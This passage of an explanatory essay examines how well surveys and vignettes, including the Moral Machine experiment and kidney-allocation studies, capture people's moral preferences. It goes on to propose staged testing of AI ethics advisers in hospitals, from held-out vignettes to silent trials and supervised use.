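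For decisions that recur often and have a stable set of options, the narrow model is the better choice, provided it declines cases outside its range. Narrow models are worst at handling remarks in the notes that the form has no field for. A language model could flag these remarks for the doctor to clarify, without changing the narrow model's weights. Before relying on this, a hospital would need to measure how many such remarks the language model misses and how many irrelevant ones it flags.

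## Simplified scenarios and real decisions

A vignette shows how much one consideration counts because it leaves out most of the others. The designers of the Amsterdam forms could raise a patient's age and change nothing else, which never happens on a ward. A clinician judging an invented patient also deals with almost none of what Hans's doctors face. They don't know how far he will recover, and his file may lack facts that matter. They have met his family, and he will die if they withdraw treatment. They can also wait a day and examine him again.

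Designers could include more details of a real case in each scenario, but every added feature means more combinations to test and more for each person to read. In practice they choose a few features and hope that the weights for those features still hold in real cases.

### What a missing feature does to the others

When a simplified scenario leaves out a feature, people guess at it, and their guesses change the weights the model learns for the features that are included.

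Suppose that people choosing between kidney patients care only about how many years of life the transplant will add, at 0.1 points a year. They don't care about age as such. A survey gives each patient's age but not the years gained, so respondents assume that a patient who is a year older will gain half a year less. Their answers then produce this weight for age:

apparent weight of age = true weight of age + (weight of years gained × change in years gained per year of age)

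= 0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05

A model with this weight fits the survey as well as any model could. In a choice between a healthy 70-year-old woman who would gain 15 years and a 50-year-old man whose other illness limits his gain to 10, the age gap is worth 20 × 0.05 = 1 point to the man, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose him. If people knew how many years each patient would gain, the woman would lead by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, and 62% would choose her.

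Some people use a patient's profile to guess at details it leaves out. In the 20 interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, eight participants used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. Another said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but then used them to guess at quality of life, which the profiles did not mention. The survey behind the kidney exchange's tie-breaking scores gave patients' ages but not how many years each would gain from a transplant, so part of respondents' strong preference for younger patients may be a preference for a longer benefit.

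A model fitted to real decisions can also be distorted by a missing fact that is unrelated to the recorded ones. Suppose a patient's wish to continue treatment adds 2 points to the score for continuing, and an unrecorded fact adds or subtracts 2 points equally often. Among patients who want to continue, the score is 4 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, so doctors continue treatment in (98% + 50%) / 2 = 74% of cases. A model that includes only the wish needs a score of 1.05 to predict 74%, so it gives the wish about half its true weight. Someone who compared this model with one fitted to vignettes might wrongly conclude that doctors care less about patients' wishes in real decisions than in vignettes.

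### Forty million choices about cars

The Moral Machine shows that designers can collect decisions on a large scale by keeping scenarios simple. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Each user saw a driverless car with failed brakes that could stay on course or swerve. One outcome killed a group of up to five characters, the other killed a second group, and the user clicked on the outcome she preferred.

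The scenarios varied nine factors: whether the car had to swerve, and whether it spared humans or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the old, women or men, fit or less fit people, people of high or low social status, pedestrians crossing legally or illegally, and pedestrians or passengers. These factors allowed about 26 million dilemmas, too many for an ordinary survey to cover when each user judged 13 at a time.

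The researchers calculated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, or roughly 75% of the time against 25% when they had to choose between the two. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

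Preferences also differed between countries. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

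Some results conflict with existing policy. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving stated in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government adopting this rule should expect an outcry the first time a car sacrifices children, though they do not say the commission was wrong.

They also list what they left out. The scenarios treated every character's fate as certain, along with the car's ability to tell children from adults. Nobody in the scenarios was related to the person choosing. The users were volunteers who had found the website, not a representative sample of any country. No driverless car had yet made such a choice, so nobody knew how opinions would change once real people had died.

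Relationships may be the most important omission for medicine. Awad and colleagues note that their earlier work found no strong effect of relationships, though only among Americans. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varied them in 1,296 prompts to six language models about someone who witnesses a crime. The closer the witness was to the offender, the less often the models favoured reporting the crime. The models nearly always answered yes when asked whether reporting was right, but much less often when asked whether people do report, and closeness had a larger effect on the second question. Answers from language models are weak evidence about people, but these illustrate how a survey that asks only what is right could miss the influence of relationships.

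### Priorities and driving policy

Critics object that neither drivers nor cars face choices like these. A car would have to be moving at an unsafe speed towards people in plain view, with failed brakes and no other way of stopping, and the pedestrians would have to stay where they were. Real crashes also involve more than two options, with uncertain results.

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accept most of this but defend the survey as a measure of priorities. They argue that simple scenarios isolate general preferences, whereas a realistic crash scenario would support conclusions only about similar crashes. They consider it irrelevant that people might act differently at the wheel, because programmers can make a car do what people think best after reflection. They would leave regulation to experts, who could use public opinion to break ties or to anticipate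 which rules will need explaining.

This is a good defence of the survey as a source of information for policymakers. It does not justify using the answers as policy, although the 2018 article ends with the hope that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences". It also does not cover a model trained to reproduce the answers, such as the small transformer that Goel and colleagues built.

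Even a policymaker who accepted the public's priorities would need to know more than the survey can show. Awad and colleagues give the example of a car passing between a truck and a cyclist. The car shifts a little risk from one to the other depending on how much room it leaves each, and over millions of journeys these small shifts determine who dies. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Self-driving cars would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists with program A, and 1 passenger and 19 cyclists with program B.

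Both programs reduce total deaths from 100 to 20, so a preference for saving more lives gives no reason to choose one over the other. A weak preference for pedestrians over passengers does not help much either, since it concerns who should die in a single crash. The programs differ in how the benefit is distributed. A cuts deaths by about 80% among passengers and 75% among cyclists, while B cuts them by 99% and 5%. The survey had no question about whether one group may receive nearly all of the benefit of a safety improvement.

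LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using dilemmas to validate decision-making algorithms at all, arguing that this misunderstands the purpose of philosophical thought experiments. Dilemmas are useful to philosophers partly because thoughtful people disagree about them, so they are a poor source of correct answers for a test. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to turning individuals' choices into a rule for every vehicle. A person making a single choice does not have to consider how pedestrians, manufacturers and city planners would respond if all cars followed the same rule.

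Another criticism is that users had to choose one group or the other and could not ask the car to treat them equally. When the psychologists Bigman and Gray offered that option in their own survey, about 80% of people said that cars should treat children and elderly people equally. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, point out that the wording favoured this answer, because the other two options mentioned killing someone while the third mentioned only equal treatment. In a second study with more neutral wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

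In unpublished data, 585,531 Moral Machine users also set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Most still favoured the young. Social status was the exception. People had tended to spare high-status characters in the scenarios, but they chose equal treatment on the slider. Each slider started near the preference that the software had estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have drawn people towards their original answers. The change on social status is more convincing because people had to move the slider away from its starting point to express it.

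A hospital could make the same mistake by training a model only on its doctors' choices in vignettes. If those choices reveal a bias that the doctors would reject when asked about it openly, the model will repeat the bias. Using both vignettes and direct questions takes little effort, and any disagreement between the answers is worth discussing before anyone fits a model.

### Asking people for their reasons

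*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* describes what clicks on a survey can miss. Between January and July 2024, the researchers held online interviews with 20 members of the American public. Each imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They first named which facts about patients should and should not count, then chose between two patients in three comparisons, explaining their reasoning as they went.

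The profiles gave six facts: years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious crimes. The interviewer built the first comparison around two facts that the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers.

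In the third comparison, patient A had one dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve participants chose A and eight chose B. One chose B because of the extra years. Another chose A because 10 years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child. A third thought the advantages cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer. A weighted sum could reproduce all three choices, but it would not represent how any of the three participants made them.

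Standard preference models assume that each feature has a constant weight, that the weights simply add up, and that a person's preferences stay the same. The participants departed from all of these assumptions:

- Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature's effect as uneven. For some, having any dependents mattered, but having two instead of one did not. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because the interviewer had told them that people survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average.
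- Some ignored small differences even in features they cared about. One disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time because the difference in years gained was larger.
- Some let one feature change the importance of another. Two said that dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough for this to be likely.
- Four changed their minds about something during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Some said that more information about the patients could change their decision.

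A constant weight misrepresents the first of these. Suppose a person gives 1 point to a patient with any dependents and 0 to a patient with none. The straight line that best fits her scores for patients with zero, one and two dependents rises by 0.5 per dependent. It therefore gives the first dependent half the weight she does, and gives the second dependent that same weight although she gives it none.

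People could also agree that a fact mattered but disagree about why. Some participants counted past drinking because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for his illness. Both groups would rank a heavy drinker lower in a survey, so they would receive similar weights. They would probably disagree about a patient who had since stopped drinking for good, but the weights would not show this.

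Most participants nevertheless chose a weighted sum or a set of if-then rules as the strategy closest to their own. They could rank the features but not put precise numbers on them. Thirteen thought AI might be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight.

The researchers conclude that linear models do not capture how people make these decisions, and that a model can be easy to read without matching how people reason. They recommend modelling each person separately, combining rules with weights, and adding short interviews to surveys. For public policy, they suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue and try to agree.

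Their evidence is strong that people reason in different ways, but weaker on whether those differences matter for prediction. Participants made only three choices each, and the reasons they gave may not have been what drove their choices, as with the cadets who gave new reasons after receiving new advice. The study that supplied two of the comparisons also found that a model based only on differences between patients fitted people's choices about as well as one that included each patient's actual values. If thresholds had a large effect on choices, including the actual values should have improved the fit. A plain sum may therefore misrepresent people's reasons but still predict most of their answers fairly well, with errors mainly in unusual cases.

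### Asking the same question again

In that earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these were repeated in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On three easy comparisons, where nearly everyone agreed, about 99% of answers matched the person's own usual choice. On three comparisons that divided people, 86% to 88% did. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent. In the smaller experiment, with 19 people and fewer features, 90% to 95% of answers matched the person's usual choice on the three comparisons that the researchers had expected to be hard.

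The 86% rate is less reassuring than it sounds because it compares each answer with the person's most common one, so it could never fall below 50%. A more natural measure is how often two answers from the same person would differ. Allowing for how much participants varied, the published averages imply that two answers would differ about one time in five on the divisive comparisons.

People wavered most when the two patients had similar total scores under the weights estimated for the person choosing. The number of differences between the patients does not explain this, since the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed on all five features. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one comparison. Unfortunately, answers to the close comparisons are also the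 most informative for estimating the weights.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices, because models of simulated participants who followed one rule perfectly agreed on only 89%. The gap between 80% and 89% suggests that people decided somewhat differently from one session to the next.

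In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar results. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions, with each patient described by eight facts. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The public as a whole may be less consistent, because these 404 were the most persistent of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks.

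The researchers also tested how this affects AI models. They grouped people by how steady their answers were and how steady the models fitted to each session were. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both ways than for people who were steady in both. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse as more time passed since training.

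People's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. If a doctor gives her usual answer to hard cases 86% of the time, a model that has learned that answer perfectly will still be wrong the other 14% of the time. METHAD's 75% agreement on held-out cases is hard to interpret partly because nobody measured how often its ethicists would have given the same answer to the same case twice.

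It is also unclear which answer a model should learn. Some people in the follow-up relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a designer should use their later answers, or they may have grown tired, in which case the designer should use the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot show which explanation is true. A hospital could repeat a few cases a week later and ask any doctor who changed her answer why she did.

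### Judging ordinary driving

The Moral Machine's scenarios are extreme as well as simple, and people may judge everyday conduct differently. The agent-deed-consequence model can describe moral judgement in both kinds of case. It holds that people simultaneously assess a person's character and intentions, the act itself and its results. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, gives the example of a benevolent person whose lie leads to an innocent person's injury. The agent is good, but the deed and the consequence are bad. The three parts correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and utilitarianism respectively.

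The Moral Machine survey could not estimate how much character and intentions count, because a car with failed brakes has neither. It varied consequences in detail, but the deeds were mostly limited to whether the car swerved and whether the pedestrians had crossed legally.

Studies of ordinary traffic can vary the agent, the deed and the consequences. A driver may be considerate or selfish, may obey or break a traffic rule, and may or may not cause a collision, which gives eight versions of the same event. *Morality on the road* introduced such a test with written, low-stakes vignettes and predicted that the deed would matter most, followed by the agent and then the consequences. If people do judge ordinary driving in this order, weights from a survey that varies mainly the consequences would be a poor guide to their judgments.

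Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, extended the approach from text to computer-generated video and immersive simulations with sound, and tested both ethicists and laypeople. Using several formats can help separate the effect of a moral feature from the effect of its presentation. For example, a collision might affect a person's judgment more when she sees and hears it than when she reads one sentence about it. A designer who used only text would then underestimate how much weight people give to harm.

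Even an immersive simulation has no real victims, and judging another driver is different from deciding what to do oneself. Lozano adds that the model describes how people judge, not how they ought to. If people blame a selfish driver more than a considerate one for the same accident, a designer still has to decide whether software should do the same. In medicine the answer may often be no, since most doctors would not want a patient's character to affect their treatment.

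### From vignettes to supervised use

A hospital can test an artificial moral adviser in four stages, each closer to real decisions than the last, so it doesn't have to rely on vignettes alone or use untested software on patients.

The first stage tests the model on vignettes that the developers kept out of training. Human judges should see some of them twice, to measure how consistent their answers are. This stage can show that a model has learned people's answers to constructed cases. Goel and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1.7 million held-out Moral Machine scenarios, but those scenarios leave out the same things as the training scenarios.

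The second stage uses past cases. The software receives only what the doctors knew at the time, and the testers compare its advice with the doctors' decisions. Unlike the simplified scenarios, these cases include incomplete files and unusual combinations of facts. However, the files omit anything nobody wrote down, and the doctors' decisions may have been wrong. A panel that doesn't know what happened to the patient could judge each case afresh, which would give the testers a second standard to compare the advice with.

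The table shows the most realistic published test of each main system.

| System | Most realistic test | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| BAIA | None | None |
| Bridge robot with ranked reasons | Small simulated grid | Simulation only |
| REV | Six invented scenarios, also used for fitting | Vignettes, none held out |
| Amsterdam life-support model | 900 choices about constructed patients, also used for fitting | Vignettes, none held out |
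| GenEth | 28 questions, about 60% of them from training | Vignettes, some held out |
| Kidney exchange with public tie-breaking | Survey choices and a simulated exchange | Vignettes and simulation |
| DecisionFlow | 200 written triage scenarios | Vignettes |
| CREA | 20 dilemmas, scored by language models | Vignettes |
| METHAD | 69 cases from published collections, a third held out each time | Between vignettes and past cases |
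| BAIT model for newborn surgery | 40 real decisions | Past cases |

METHAD falls between simplified scenarios and real decisions because authors had already selected and tidied its cases for publication. The newborn surgery model was tested against real decisions and agreed with 80% of them, which makes its test the most direct comparison between vignettes and practice for any of these systems. The result is encouraging, but the test included only 40 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

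Two hospitals were already using versions of BAIT by 2021, but none of these systems has a published result from the third stage, a silent trial. In a silent trial, the software would produce advice on current cases while an ethics committee discussed them, but nobody involved in the patient's care would see the advice. Someone would have to fill in the form under normal conditions, with facts missing and the patient's condition changing. After each meeting, members could write down anything that influenced them but had no field on the form. The designers could then add fields for factors that came up repeatedly, such as relatives' travel plans.

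A silent trial also needs a human comparison. If a second committee read the same cases and agreed with the first on 80% of them, software that also agreed with the first on 80% would be doing as well as the second committee. With only 60 cases, the margin of error on an 80% rate is about 10 percentage points either way. Rare mistakes are even harder to rule out. If the software never recommended overriding a valid refusal in those 60 cases, it might still do so in as many as one case in 20. Several hospitals would need to pool their cases, and the developers should test refusals separately with vignettes written for the purpose.

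The silent trial cannot show how the advice affects people, because nobody receives it. The fourth stage, supervised use, is meant to show this. The committee records its own view before it sees the advice and remains free to reject it. Some hospitals, chosen at random, could receive the advice while others worked as before. Independent reviewers could compare the committee's first and final decisions without knowing which was which, and judge whether the changes were improvements. Survival would be a poor measure of success, since a good decision may be to let a patient die. The hospital should decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as a single case in which the advice led doctors to override a competent patient's refusal.
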